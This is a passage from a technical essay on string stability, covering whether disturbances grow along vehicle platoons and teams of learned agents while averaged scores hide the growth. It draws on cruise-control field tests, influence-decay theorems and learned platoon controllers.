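Some recent cars fail an even easier test, which is to settle at a steady speed behind a leader driving at constant speed. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, drove three cars with advanced driver assistance about 3,000 km in Germany. Behind a constant-speed leader, one car's speed kept swinging by about 0.9 m/s either way, with a period of 27 seconds. This is a failure of internal stability, but it also matters for the cars behind. If they responded like the fitted model of Vehicle A, each would amplify a swing of that period by more than a fifth.

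The oscillation had an almost unmeasurable effect on the car itself, raising its fuel use by about 1 percent. Donà and colleagues then added the oscillation to the leader's speed in simulated platoons and found effects that a test of the car alone would have missed nearly all of. The ratio of the last car's slowdown to the leader's rose by 3 percent with five vehicles and by 19 percent with twenty. With twenty, the root-mean-square acceleration across the platoon also more than doubled.

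Two production systems may be string stable. One is the Toyota RAV4's, which seemed to damp disturbances at every gap setting and on both tracks in tests by Ciuffo and colleagues. They didn't test it in every position in the platoon, so they treat the result as a reason for more experiments.

The evidence is better for the other candidate, which is an "automated lane keeping system" rather than ordinary adaptive cruise control. European rules allow such a system to drive on motorways without the driver being responsible while it is on. In November 2023, researchers tested a Mercedes with one in congested traffic in Germany. The car slowed less than the car ahead in every disturbance they recorded. The median ratio of its slowdown to that of the car ahead was 0.83, compared with 1.31 for the same car's adaptive cruise control. The two systems kept similar time gaps, at 1.6 and 1.5 seconds,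 but the automated system reacted in 0.8 seconds instead of 2.6.

If seven such cars in a row each had a ratio of 0.83, a 6 mph slowdown would shrink to 1.6 mph. Nobody has tested such a platoon, and the existing tests covered only speeds up to 60 km/h in good weather. Few people will be able to buy the system soon. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes dropped its plan to offer an updated version in the 2026 S-Class and will instead sell a driver-assistance system in the United States while it develops a faster successor.

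## Whether the argument carries over to cooperative reinforcement learning

The cars in these tests passed on deviations in a physical quantity, speed, under a rule that an engineer wrote. In a team of learned agents, the deviation may be a different choice of action, and the rule comes from training. A disturbance could still grow from agent to agent while the team's score looks good, but only under conditions that a line of cars meets almost automatically and a learned team may not meet.

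### Translating the terms

The table pairs each platoon term with its closest counterpart in a team of learned agents. A hop is one link in the network of agents that directly affect one another.

| In a platoon | In a learned team |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Agent |
| Position in the line | Number of hops from the disturbed agent |
| Disturbance | A change to one agent's state or action at one moment |
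| Speed deviation | The resulting change in another agent's state or action |
| Link gain | The combined sensitivity of the environment and the policy to a neighbour's state |
| Average error | Team return |

The link gain is the hardest to translate. How a car responds to the car ahead depends on both its controller and its engine and brakes. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, make a similar split for learned agents. They measure change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Three matrices hold the largest possible effects within one step:

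- $E^s$ is the effect of one agent's state on another's next state when all actions stay the same.
- $E^a$ is the effect of one agent's action on another's next state.
- $\Pi$ is the effect of one agent's state on another's choice of action.

The combined sensitivity is

$$H = E^s + E^a\,\Pi.$$

The product covers influence that passes through a policy, where a changed state changes an action, which then changes a state elsewhere. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, agent 2's next state is a copy of agent 1's last action, so $E^a$ is as large as it can be. But if a change in agent 1's state shifts the probabilities of its actions by at most 0.1, the influence of that state on agent 2 is also at most 0.1. Training can therefore change the gain by changing the policy, just as an engineer can by retuning a controller.

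Total variation distance measures how likely a deviation is to pass from one agent to the next, but not how large it becomes. Without noise, the distance is at its maximum of 1 whether a follower ends up 1 km/h or 50 km/h too slow. For measuring size, the ratio between neighbours' deviations in paired runs, described in the section on averages, is a better counterpart of the link gain.

### What has to be true

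A good score can hide a disturbance that grows through a learned team if five premises hold.

1. Each agent's output affects another agent's input, along a path of several agents.
2. The agents enlarge some of the deviations that reach them.
3. The enlargements compound along the path.
4. The score averages over the agents.
5. The tests use teams too small for the growth to become obvious.

The fourth premise is easy to check and often true. For example, *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) defines the team's reward as the mean of the agents' individual rewards.

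There is a practical reason to expect the fifth as well. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses a line of ten agents, with two states and three actions each, to calculate exactly how distant agents affect one another. Even this small team has $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, combinations of states and actions. Simulations can handle much larger teams than exact calculations can.

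Most of the objections concern the second and third premises.

### Limits on actions

An agent with a limited range of actions can only pass on a limited deviation, but that limit may be too high to help. If each agent enlarges a deviation by 21 percent, one that starts at 1 percent of the full range reaches the limit after 25 agents, and every later agent swings across the whole range. In the eight-car test of commercial cruise control, the last car reached such a limit when its speed fell below the system's minimum.

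A cap on deviations makes one definition of string stability useless, the one that only requires deviations to stay within a bound that doesn't depend on the length of the chain. If no state can ever be more than 10 units off, every chain meets that definition, however badly the agents behave. Besselink and Johansson's definition is still informative, because it requires small enough disturbances to stay small in chains of every length. A chain in which each agent doubles the previous agent's deviation, up to a cap of 10, doesn't meet this requirement.

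The objection holds when every action in the range is acceptable at any time. For example, if a heating controller can change a room's temperature by at most half a degree, it doesn't matter whether the deviations grow to that size.

### Gains that depend on size

A neural network is nonlinear, so the gain measured with one disturbance may not hold for another. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports an example in which the highest gain between neighbours under a learned policy was 1.0011 for one kind of disturbance, which is almost no amplification, but 4.6056 for large, slow disturbances.

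Because of this dependence on size, a test that uses only large or only small disturbances can mislead. Suppose an agent that receives a deviation of size $d$ passes on $2d/(1+d)$. This nearly doubles small deviations and shrinks any above 1. After ten agents, a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.91, while one of 10 shrinks to about 1. A test with only the large disturbance would suggest that the team damps disturbances. An agent that passes on $d^2$ instead shrinks deviations below 1 and amplifies those above 1. After three such agents, a deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.004, but one of 1.5 grows to 26.

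Policies with only a few possible actions are an extreme case. If an agent brakes whenever the gap falls below 20 metres, a change of one centimetre near that threshold can determine whether it brakes. The gain for tiny deviations is therefore enormous near the threshold and zero everywhere else.

This objection rules out calculating growth by measuring the gain on one link and raising it to the power of the chain's length. Growth may still occur, so a tester has to try disturbances of several sizes in chains of several lengths, which is more work than testing linear controllers.

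### Agents that differ

As in a platoon, links that shrink a deviation can offset links that amplify it, even when the average gain is above 1. Gains that alternate between 1.3 and 0.75 average 1.025, but each pair of links shrinks a deviation by 2.5 percent. Separately trained agents may differ this much, and the gain measured on one link is then a poor guide to the gains of the others.

The objection is weaker when engineers train a single policy and give every agent a copy, which is common because it saves training time. A weakness in the policy then recurs at every link. Identical agents can still have different gains if they face different conditions, for example if one car is on a slope and the next is not.

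### Branches and loops

Most networks of agents are not simple chains. In a branching network, a disturbance can shrink at every link while its total effect grows. If each agent affects three others with a gain of 0.5, then after three hops 27 agents each deviate by an eighth of the original disturbance, and their deviations add up to about 3.4 times the original. In a power grid, where total load matters, this sum may be more important than the largest single deviation.

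A disturbance can also reach an agent by several routes. To bound its total effect, Chakraborty and colleagues multiply the entries of $H$ along each route and add up the results for all routes, including those that pass through the same agent many times. They prove that the sum is finite if the spectral radius of $H$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The older test requires each row of the matrix to add up to less than 1, so that the total influence on each agent is less than 1.

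Chakraborty and colleagues present the eigenvalue test as an improvement because more systems pass it. Their illustration has two agents. Each keeps 0.6 of its own past state, and the first also influences the second with a strength of 0.6:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.6, so the system passes. It fails the row test, because the second row adds up to 1.2.

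For growth along a chain, however, the row test is the more useful one. Extend the same pattern to a one-way chain of any length. The eigenvalues are still 0.6, so the chain still passes. But at $k$ hops from the disturbed agent, the sum over all routes is

$$\frac{1}{0.4}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^k = 2.5 \times 1.5^k,$$

which is 2.5 for the disturbed agent itself and about 144 ten hops away. The pattern is the same as in the doubling chain from the section on definitions, where every error dies out in time but the peaks grow along the line. The eigenvalue test therefore corresponds to stability over time, and the row test is closer to a limit on link gains. The sum is only an upper bound, so the true effect may be much smaller, but the eigenvalue test can't rule out the growth.

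The platoon model fits teams with loops or branches less well, for two reasons. A ring has no last agent, so a position profile has to use the distance from the disturbed agent. Effects that reach an agent by two routes can also cancel, for example when one neighbour's reaction makes it speed up and another's makes it slow down. Adding up the sizes of the effects can't show this cancellation, but a paired run of the whole team can. If every agent directly affects every other, there is no meaningful path, and the first premise fails.

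### Random policies

Many learned policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on a score for each action. In a softmax policy, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if a change in a neighbour's state can alter the scores by at most $L$, it can shift the action probabilities by at most $L/(2\tau)$. With $L = 1$, this limit is 0.25 at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0.25 the limit is 2, which is uninformative because the shift can't exceed 1.

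So randomness weakens the influence between agents and lowers reward somewhat. If a team stays that random in use, this may be enough to keep disturbances from growing. But engineers often remove the randomness after training and have each agent always take the action with the highest score, which is equivalent to a temperature close to zero. This removes the protection, so a team that damped disturbances in training can amplify them in use.

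Random choices are also disturbances themselves, and they enter at every agent, like the radio noise in Vargas and colleagues' platoons.

### Does team return punish growth?

The strongest objection is that team return includes the performance of agents at the end of the chain, so training that raises the return should also reduce any error growth that makes those agents perform badly. This objection holds if training uses long chains with frequent disturbances and the reward fully penalizes large errors. A policy that amplified disturbances would then score badly, and training would tend to replace it.

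Training runs often fall short of this. When the team's reward is the mean of 50 individual rewards, each between 0 and some maximum, one agent's complete failure lowers it by at most 2 percent of that maximum. A small improvement in every agent's ordinary performance may raise the team's reward more than preventing that failure would.

Discounting can dilute the penalty further. Suppose a disturbance moves one hop per time step and grows by a factor $g$ at each hop, and its cost is proportional to its size. Seen from the moment of the disturbance, the cost at the agent $k$ hops away counts for

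$$\gamma^k g^k = (\gamma g)^k.$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$, a deviation that grows by 10 percent per hop contributes less to the return the further it travels, because $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$. The incentive to prevent this growth during training is then weakest where the deviation is largest. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the contribution shrinks only if the deviation grows by less than about 1 percent per hop, so the effect depends strongly on the discount factor.

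Some researchers add the missing penalty. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much one agent could reduce another's return by changing its action for a single step, which is close to a disturbance test. The behaviour with the highest task reward isn't always the most robust by this measure. One of the paper's two remedies sometimes replaces an agent's action with a harmful one during training, and the other changes the reward to include a term for this vulnerability. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) likewise recommends that the training objective for models that predict platoon movements include disturbance amplification as well as accuracy at each point.

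### Influence decay with discounted rewards

The closest thing to string stability in reinforcement-learning theory is influence decay, which Qu, Wierman and Li call the exponential decay property. In their networks, an agent's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total of agent $i$'s rewards if the team starts in the joint state $s$, takes the joint action $a$ and then follows its policies. Influence decay holds if there are constants $c > 0$ and $\rho < 1$ such that

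$$|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s',a')| \le c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}$$

for every agent $i$, every distance $\kappa$, all policies of the allowed kind, and any two starting points that agree for all agents within $\kappa$ hops of $i$. Changes further away than $\kappa$ hops can then alter agent $i$'s prospects only by an amount that shrinks geometrically with distance.

Researchers want this property because it reduces the computation that learning requires. If distant agents have little effect on an agent, it can estimate its future rewards from its neighbourhood alone. In the line of ten agents with two states and three actions each, a table that covers an agent and its neighbour on each side needs 216 entries instead of the 60 million needed to cover all ten.

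Qu, Wierman and Li prove that with discounted rewards, influence decay always holds at the rate $\rho = \gamma$. The proof compares two runs of the same team whose starting states and actions match within $\kappa$ hops of agent $i$ and differ beyond that. Every reward is between 0 and $\bar r$.

1. A difference can move only one hop per step. From step 0 to step $\kappa$, agent $i$'s states and actions have the same probabilities in both runs, so its expected rewards are the same too.
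2. From step $\kappa + 1$ on, the expected rewards may differ, but never by more than $\bar r$. Discounting reduces the difference at step $t$ to at most $\gamma^t \bar r$.
3. Adding up the differences gives

$$|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s',a')| \le \sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\bar r = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

The proof relies on bounded rewards and on influence taking one time step to travel each hop. It doesn't assume that any agent damps disturbances. The second step of the proof allows a distant change to ruin agent $i$'s rewards completely and permanently, as long as the damage arrives late.

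A simple chain reaches this bound exactly. Every agent's state is 0 or 1, and its reward equals its state. The first agent never changes its state, and every other agent copies the state of the one ahead. If all start at 1, each receives a reward of 1 at every step. If the first agent starts at 0 instead, the agent $k$ hops behind it loses its reward from step $k$ on, a discounted loss of $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Influence decay holds even though the disturbance passes down the chain undiminished. It would also hold if each agent doubled the deviation it received up to some cap, since the proof allows any behaviour with bounded rewards.

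The decay can also be very slow. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound at seven hops ($\kappa = 7$) is $0.99^8$, or 92 percent, of its largest possible value, $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, and it takes 229 hops to fall below 10 percent. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 43 percent at seven hops and falls below 10 percent at 21. The agents can behave identically in both cases. *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same bound to justify ignoring distant agents and describes their influence as diminishing rapidly with distance, which is fair for $\gamma = 0.9$ but not for 0.99.

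Later extensions make it even clearer that the bound measures delay. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems*, consider networks with links that appear and disappear at random, some of them over long distances. Their bound is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{X}\big],$$

with rewards of at most 1, where $X$ is the number of steps before a change from beyond $\kappa$ hops can first affect agent $i$'s reward. This is just the expected discount at the time of arrival. If influence can cross three hops per step, a change eight hops away arrives after three steps, and the bound for $\gamma = 0.99$ is 97 percent of its largest value. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*, derive a baseline rate from the limited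 speed of propagation for agents whose states are continuous, as speeds and temperatures are.

Qu, Wierman and Li also prove that influence decays faster, at the rate $\gamma\mu$, if the probabilities of each agent's state and action approach their long-run values at least as fast as $c'\mu^t$ for some $\mu < 1$. This condition does restrict the agents' behaviour, but it requires the effect of the starting state to fade over time, which is closer to internal stability than to string stability. In a long chain without damping, a change still affects a distant agent fully when it arrives, so the constant $c'$ has to grow with the length of the chain, which cancels the faster decay.

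### Influence decay without discounting

In a communication network that runs for years, today's traffic matters no more than next week's, so the designers may prefer to maximise the average reward per step. The function $Q_i$ then adds up the differences between agent $i$'s expected rewards and its long-run average reward, without discounting. Late effects count as much as early ones, and the proof for discounted rewards no longer works.

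The result also isn't always true. It fails for the copying chain if the first agent's state flips with a probability of 5 percent at each step. Starting that agent at 1 instead of 0 changes its expected reward by 1 at first, then by 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The same changes reach the agent fifty hops back fifty steps later and also add up to 10, so the influence doesn't decay with distance.

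For average rewards, therefore, Qu, Lin and colleagues need a condition on how strongly the agents affect one another. Let $C_{ij}$ be the largest change, in total variation distance, that a different current state of agent $j$ can cause in the next state of agent $i$. For an agent's influence on itself, $C_{ii}$, both its state and its action may change. If

$$\sum_j C_{ij} \le \rho < 1 \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

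and no reward is larger than $\bar r$ in size, then influence decay holds at the rate $\rho$ with $c = \bar r/(1-\rho)$.

The proof again compares two runs whose starting states differ only for agents more than $\kappa$ hops from agent $i$. It bounds how far each agent's probabilities can differ between the runs. The bound starts at 0 for agents within $\kappa$ hops and 1 for the others. After each step, an agent's new bound is the sum of all agents' old bounds, weighted by the matching $C_{ij}$. These weights add up to at most $\rho$, so the largest bound shrinks by at least that factor every step. The difference can first reach agent $i$ at step $\kappa + 1$, when it is at most $\rho^{\kappa+1}$, and summing the bounds from then on gives the result.

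This theorem does involve damping. If each agent in a line has an influence of 0.4 on itself and 0.2 on each neighbour, these influences sum to at most 0.8. At seven hops, the bound is 17 percent of its largest value, and discounting the rewards would not raise it. The condition resembles Besselink and Johansson's requirement that the gain from the vehicle ahead stay below a fixed number smaller than 1, although here an agent's influence on itself also counts.

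The copying chain just misses the condition, since each follower's influences add up to exactly 1. If every follower copied wrongly 5 percent of the time, the sum would be 0.9, and the effect on the agent fifty hops back would drop from 10 to about 0.05. The effect would drop because the followers' own mistakes masked the disturbance, not because they had become better at correcting errors. A team can therefore meet the condition because it is noisy, even if it performs poorly.

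Conversely, a well-designed platoon would usually fail the condition, even if every link damps disturbances strongly. A car's speed barely changes in a tenth of a second, so unless the noise is huge, the distributions of next speed for a car starting at 50 km/h and one starting at 100 km/h hardly overlap. The car's influence on its own next state is therefore already close to 1, which leaves almost no room for the influence of the car ahead. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so failing it isn't evidence of growth.

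Qu, Lin and colleagues also ran numerical checks on 100 randomly generated problems on the line of ten agents and found that decay was common. This is weak evidence about trained teams, because the policies were random too, and training could make agents respond much more sharply to their neighbours. Researchers still use the condition, for instance in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026).

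Therefore, neither theorem can replace a disturbance test. Influence decay holds for any team with discounted rewards and local interactions, even one that amplifies disturbances. The average-reward condition excludes many teams that damp disturbances.

### Which tasks the model fits

The platoon model fits best when influence runs mainly in one direction, each agent's state can be off target by varying amounts, and each agent corrects its own error after a delay. Examples include learned controllers for platoons and supply chains in which each firm uses a learned ordering policy. A firm that has to rebuild its stock after demand rises is like a car that has to regain its following distance.

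The argument partly fits traffic lights. In Qu, Wierman and Li's model, each road's state is the number of cars waiting to make each turn, and the actions are the green lights. Cars that leave one junction arrive at the next, so a disturbance has a path to follow. A surplus of ten cars can't become twenty at the next junction, and it usually splits among several roads, but bunching can grow if each light lets a long queue through all at once. The model also caps each queue and drops any cars beyond the cap, so a full road never blocks the road behind it. A policy could therefore score well in this model without being tested on such blocking, the most familiar way that city traffic jams spread.

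Coupled oscillators are another partial fit. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses them as a test problem because they can represent generators that have to turn in step on a power grid. Each neighbour pulls on an oscillator's phase in proportion to the sine of their phase difference. The pull acts in both directions and has a maximum strength, so a single link gain is not very informative here. Paired runs would still show whether a disturbance to one generator grows as it spreads to more distant generators.

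In an epidemic, where each agent is either infected or healthy, a deviation can spread to more agents but can't grow in size. If each infected agent infects more than one other on average, the number of cases compounds until few healthy neighbours are left. The second and third premises then hold for the total effect but not for any single agent.

The premise that errors grow as they pass between agents fails in networks where influence naturally weakens as it travels. *Signal attenuation enables scalable decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning over networks* (2025) uses this weakening to derive influence decay for average rewards.

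The model doesn't fit tasks in which the agents mainly have to agree. In the StarCraft battles common in research on learned teams, agents often win by all attacking the weakest enemy at once. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that alters what the agents observe so that they disagree about which enemy is weakest. This splits their fire immediately, without any deviation passing from agent to agent, and the damage is visible in the win rate.

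Graph colouring doesn't fit either. Each agent picks a colour and gets a reward if none of its neighbours has the same one. Qu, Lin and colleagues use this task to argue that influence decay can't hold in general for average rewards, because finding the best policies is intractable in the worst case. But in their version an agent's choice of colour can't depend on its state, so the influence of a changed colour stops at the neighbours' rewards, one hop away. The task is hard only because a good combination of colours is hard to find.

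## What learned platoon controllers do to disturbances

Learned platoon controllers test the argument most directly, because the agents form a line and the size of their errors can be measured. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (2020), an early test of this kind, Chu, Chinchali and Katti trained teams of agents to drive eight simulated cars and compared six learning methods by score. With the best methods, the first car settled at its target speed and distance, but disturbances persisted further down the line, which the scores didn't show.

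### Eight simulated cars

Each run lasts 60 seconds, and every car makes a decision ten times a second. A car's cost at each step is

$$(h - 20)^2 + (v - v^*)^2 + 0.1\,u^2,$$

where $h$ is the gap ahead in metres, $v$ is the car's speed, $v^*$ is the target speed and $u$ is the acceleration. The car's reward is minus this cost, and the team's reward is the mean over all eight cars. A gap below 1 metre counts as a collision, which costs every car 1,000 points.

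In the catch-up task, all the cars start at 15 m/s, and the first has a gap of 60 to 80 metres to close. In the slow-down task, the target speed starts at 22.5 to 37.5 m/s and falls steadily to 15 m/s over 30 seconds.

Chu and colleagues then tested the trained teams in 50 more runs of each task, with zero as a perfect score. The best method was FPrint, which also shows each agent how likely its neighbours were to choose each action a moment earlier. It scored −57.8 in catch-up and −697.9 in slow-down. Chu and colleagues' own method, NeurComm, in which neighbouring agents exchange learned messages, scored −94.6 and −934.7. The worst scores among the other methods were −419.7 in catch-up and −2,209 in slow-down.

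The slow-down scores combine poor spacing with collisions, which happened in 8 of the 50 runs with FPrint and 13 with NeurComm. The study excludes these runs from its average gap and speed, so FPrint's average gap of 18.2 metres covers only the runs without a collision. Average speed can also mislead, because cars that never closed the opening gap would still average the target of 15 m/s. The method with the worst catch-up score averaged exactly 15.00 m/s.

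To check string stability, Chu and colleagues plotted the gap and speed of the first and last cars over time for FPrint and NeurComm. The plots show that the disturbance reached the last car, but they leave out the cars in between, so we can't tell whether it grew steadily or at one particular link.

In the same study's traffic-light task, a good score hid a different problem. On a simulated network of 28 junctions in Monaco, NeurComm had the shortest queues, averaging 1.27 vehicles compared with 1.93 for agents that learned independently. But the average trip delay was 569 seconds with NeurComm and 295 with the independent agents. Chu and colleagues suspect that the trained lights blocked short roads at the edge of the network, which would keep cars out of the rest of the network while adding little to the measured queues.

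### Why the back of the line didn't settle

Chu and colleagues suggest two causes: the hand-designed controller that turns the agents' choices into acceleration, and delays in sharing information. The first can be checked with the condition for time-gap controllers.

The agents don't set the acceleration directly. Each one picks a setting for a standard formula from traffic research, the optimal velocity model:

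$$a = c\,[V(h) - v] + k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v).$$

Here $V(h)$ is the speed that suits a gap of $h$, and $c$ and $k_2$ can each be 0 or 0.5, which gives four settings. *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual form of $V(h)$, which rises along half a cosine wave from zero at a stopping distance to the maximum speed at a longer distance. The 2020 study sets these distances to 5 and 35 metres and the maximum speed to 30 m/s, so at a gap of 20 metres $V$ is 15 m/s and rises by about 1.57 m/s per metre of gap.

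Near that point, the formula is equivalent to a time-gap controller with $k_1 = 1.57c$ and a time gap of 0.64 seconds. The string stability condition $k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h \ge 2$ then becomes

$$c + 2k_2 \ge 3.14,$$

but the largest value the agents can choose is 1.5. With both constants at 0.5, the link gain peaks at 1.14 for a swing of about ten seconds, so such a swing grows 2.6-fold over the seven links from the first car to the last. With only $c$ at 0.5, the peak is 1.85. If $c$ is 0, the car doesn't amplify swings in speed, but it never corrects its gap either.

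Every setting that corrects the gap therefore amplifies slow swings if the car keeps using it. A policy can switch settings ten times a second and might do better than any fixed setting, but the agents had poor options. This calculation supports the first explanation.

Delay is a less complete explanation. NeurComm passes messages from neighbour to neighbour, one step at a time, so information from the front reaches the back a few tenths of a second late. But FPrint, one of the two methods in the plots, doesn't relay messages this way.

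A third possible cause is how the agents weighed one another's rewards in training. Chu and colleagues introduced a "spatial discount", which makes each agent count the rewards of distant agents less. Agent $i$ tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \sum_j \alpha^{d_{ij}}\, r_{j,t},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between agents $i$ and $j$, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the reward of an agent seven places away counts for 0.21 of its full value. Unlike influence decay, which describes how much distant agents really affect one another, the spatial discount is the designer's choice. It makes learning easier because an agent with only local information can't explain what happens to rewards far away.

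Discounting costs by distance along the platoon also weakens the incentive to protect cars at the back, much as discounting over time can. The cost is the square of the deviation, so with $\alpha = 0.8$, the discounted cost shrinks from each car to the next even when the deviation grows, provided it grows by less than about 12 percent per car.

But the discount can't explain the main result, because NeurComm worked best with $\alpha = 1$ in both tasks, which means no discount. FPrint used 1 in catch-up and 0.9 in slow-down. The value 0.8 was best only for two weaker methods in slow-down.

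### Measuring damping in a learned controller

Several later studies try to improve damping through training. *Improving String Stability in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Through Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that most multi-agent methods don't handle string stability adequately, even when the agents communicate. Its method includes an extra reward based on how much an inferred "motivation" changes each agent's policy.

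Liu and colleagues train agents to cope with delay by adding to each agent's input the actions it has chosen but not yet carried out. Each agent proposes an acceleration, along with settings that the optimal velocity model uses to compute a second one. A filter applies whichever acceleration earns the higher reward. The filter does not check link gains, so it protects string stability only to the extent that the reward favors it.

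To test whether such methods work, researchers need a measure of damping that doesn't require a transfer function. Yi, Xu and Wang (2026), in *An integrated deep reinforcement learning-linear control strategy for longitudinal control*, review the measures in earlier papers and find none that establishes string stability.

Some papers apply a rule at each moment, such as requiring a follower to drive slower than the car ahead. Yi and colleagues object that such rules have no theoretical link to string stability, and this one can even reward amplification. If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h and the car ahead slows to 90, a follower that slows to 80 obeys the rule but doubles the drop in speed.

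Others add up a quantity over time. One reward penalises the squared speed difference between a car and the car ahead. But a follower that smooths out the leader's swings has to differ from it in speed, so this reward is highest for exact copying, which is a link gain of 1. A better measure, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares accelerations:

$$m_i = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t a_i(t)^2}{\sum_t a_{i-1}(t)^2}}.$$

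A value below 1 means the follower's acceleration had less energy than that of the car ahead. Yi and colleagues object that the result depends on the length of the observation.

For example, suppose a car brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds, and its follower starts braking 1.5 seconds after it does, at 2.4 m/s², also for two seconds. Over the whole event the ratio is 1.2, so the follower amplifies the disturbance. If the recording stops 2.5 seconds after the first car starts braking, it includes only half of the follower's braking, and the ratio is 0.85.

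Longer windows solve this problem, but slow swings need very long ones. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* predicts platoon movements three seconds ahead and classifies each prediction as stable or unstable from ratios within those three seconds. It reports that only 0.65 percent of predictions for five-vehicle platoons were unstable. The fitted model of one commercial car amplified a 35-second swing by 28 percent per link. This test could easily miss such growth because three seconds covers less than a tenth of the swing.

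Starting conditions also affect the ratio. In the tests by Yi and colleagues, some followers started with a large gap and sped up to close it, which raised their ratio above 1 for reasons unrelated to the car ahead. A paired run would remove this effect because the followers would close the gap the same way with and without the disturbance.

Averaging the ratios over many tests hides still more cases in which a disturbance grew. Yi and colleagues tested two purely learned controllers, trained with the algorithms TD3 and DDPG, on 386 recorded stretches of human driving. The mean ratios were 0.88 and 0.94, and their results table lists both controllers as "stable". Yet the TD3 controller had a ratio above 1 in 21 percent of the tests, and the DDPG controller in 13 percent.

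### A policy that sets the gains of a linear controller

Yi and colleagues get round the missing transfer function by not letting the policy control the acceleration directly. It chooses three gains for a linear controller,

$$u = k_x\,e + k_v\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v) + k_a\,a_{\text{ahead}},$$

where $e$ is the spacing error for a time gap $T$ of 1.1 seconds, and $a_{\text{ahead}}$ is the acceleration of the car ahead, received by radio with a delay of 0.2 seconds. Engineers already know how to test this controller for string stability. For slow swings, the condition is

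$$k_x T^2 + 2k_v T + 2k_a \ge 2.$$

This is the classical time-gap condition with an extra term for the radio data. With $k_x = 0.3$, $k_v = 0.5$ and $k_a = 0.3$, the left side is 2.06, compared with 1.46 without the radio data. Further conditions cover faster swings and account for the delay and the lag in the car's response.

At every step, a program checks the three gains the policy proposes. If they fail, it searches outward from them until it finds a set that passes, so the correction stays small. If it finds none within its limits, it keeps the original gains, so the method can't guarantee that every step passes. In the tests, all the gains passed.

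A controller could also pass the conditions at every step and still not be string stable. The conditions come from a transfer function, which describes a controller with fixed gains, but here the policy can change the gains at each step in response to what the cars do. A playground swing slows down if the rider's legs stay in any one position, but it can go higher if the rider moves them at the right moments. Similarly, switching between gains that each damp disturbances could, in principle, amplify one. The guarantee is therefore most convincing when the gains change slowly. The derivation also assumes that no gain is negative, although the permitted range is −2 to 2.

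The mean acceleration ratio was 0.71, compared with 1.01 for a cooperative cruise controller with fixed gains and 1.04 for the human drivers in the recordings. The ratio was below 1 in 98 percent of the tests. The average time gap was 1.41 seconds, close to the 1.39 seconds of the purely learned controllers. The reward covers only safety, comfort and efficiency, and the mean ratio stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 when their weights were changed. This suggests that the damping comes mainly from the linear controller and its check, not from the reward.

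Those figures are for one follower behind a recorded leader. Yi and colleagues also simulated ten automated cars behind a leader that braked at up to 7.6 m/s², and reported the ratio at each position. The table shows five of the ten positions, and its last column is the product of the ratios of all the cars up to that position.

| Position | Ratio to the car ahead | Ratio to the leader |
|---|---|---|
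| 1 | 0.45 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.072 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.027 |

The tenth car's acceleration was less than 3 percent of the leader's. In a platoon of 100 cars, the ratio reached 0.97 at the 39th car and then stayed between 0.978 and 0.989.

Yi and colleagues attribute the rising ratios to later cars having little disturbance left to remove. A linear chain suggests a more specific reason, which is that the first few cars remove the fast swings and leave the slow ones, for which the link gain is always close to 1. Under either explanation, the ratios provide evidence that the average score can't, and they cover more cars than most field tests of cruise control.

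### A learned correction with limited gain

Another approach adds a small learned correction to a conventional controller. In *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees*, Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026) start with a linear time-gap controller and a separate estimator that cancels most outside disturbances. A neural network then corrects for what is left, for instance because a vehicle is heavier than the designers assumed.

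The correction $\mu$ comes from a recurrent equilibrium network, a type of network with memory whose gain a designer can limit. After training, a program moves the network's parameters to the nearest values that satisfy this limit. The energy of $\mu$ then can't exceed a fixed multiple $\gamma_m$ of the energy of the network's inputs, whatever the network has learned.

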